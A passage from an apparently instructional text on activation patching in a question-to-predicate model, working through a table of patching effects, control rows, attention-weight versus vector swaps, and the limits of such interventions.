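| ? ← ? | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| All six | – | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

For "located", $D$ drops from log(0.95/0.01) = 4.55 to log(0.10/0.80) = −2.08. The "When" question has a $D$ of −4.55, so the effect is (4.55 + 2.08) / (4.55 + 4.55) = 0.73. In this example, the darkest cell is at "Where", but the predicate depends mostly on the position of "located".

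The rows for "Carew" and "Cross" are controls, because these words are the same in both questions. Their vectors still differ a little between the questions, since each one also encodes the words around it. A large effect at "Cross" would mean the encoder had moved information about the predicate there. The last row checks the procedure. Replacing all six vectors gives the decoder exactly what it receives for the "When" question, so any effect other than 1 would point to a programming error.

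Another useful control would be to copy the vector at "located" from a question about a different monument, such as "Where is Tower Bridge located ?". This replacement disturbs the model but should not change the predicate. If the probability of `dbo_location` still fell sharply, the effect in the table could be damage from the swap itself.

Researchers learn different things depending on when they replace a word's vector. Replacing the initial vector before the encoder runs is the same as replacing the word in the question, while replacing the encoder's final vector changes only one position. If replacing the word "located" has a large effect but replacing the final vector at its position has none, the encoder must have moved the information to other positions.

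Researchers can also test a head's attention weights separately from the vectors they multiply. They would run the "Where" question with the head's weights copied from the "When" run, then run it again with only the vectors copied. Suppose the head puts 0.50 on the first word and 0.25 on the fifth for both questions, with the same weights everywhere else. Copying the weights would then change nothing, but copying the vectors might switch the predicate from location to year. The attention map would show which words the head draws on, while the difference between the two predicates would lie entirely in the vectors.

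### Limits of these interventions

A patched run combines vectors in a way that no real question does. In the example, the decoder receives a vector for "built" surrounded by vectors from a question about location, which could cause what Li and Janson call spoofing. A vector from a real question is more natural than a row of zeros, but the combination may still be new to the model.

The measure $D$ can fail to show such a breakdown because it compares only two predicates. If the probabilities fell to 0.001 for location and 0.01 for year, the effect would be 0.75, about the same as for "located" in the table, even though the model would almost certainly write neither predicate. Reporting both probabilities alongside the effect makes the breakdown visible.

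A small effect does not prove that a position is irrelevant, because "Where" and "located" may each be enough to determine the predicate. Replacing both vectors at once would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly, so researchers can test only a few. Later parts of the model may also compensate for the change, as Kadem and Zheng warn for head removal.

Finally, a result from one pair of questions might depend on the name "Carew Cross", on these two templates or on one model's random starting point. Repeating the test with many monuments would show whether the name matters, but the questions would still share the same two templates. To support a general mapping, researchers would have to copy the vector for "located" into questions with different wording, including patterns absent from training, and find that `dbo_location` usually follows.
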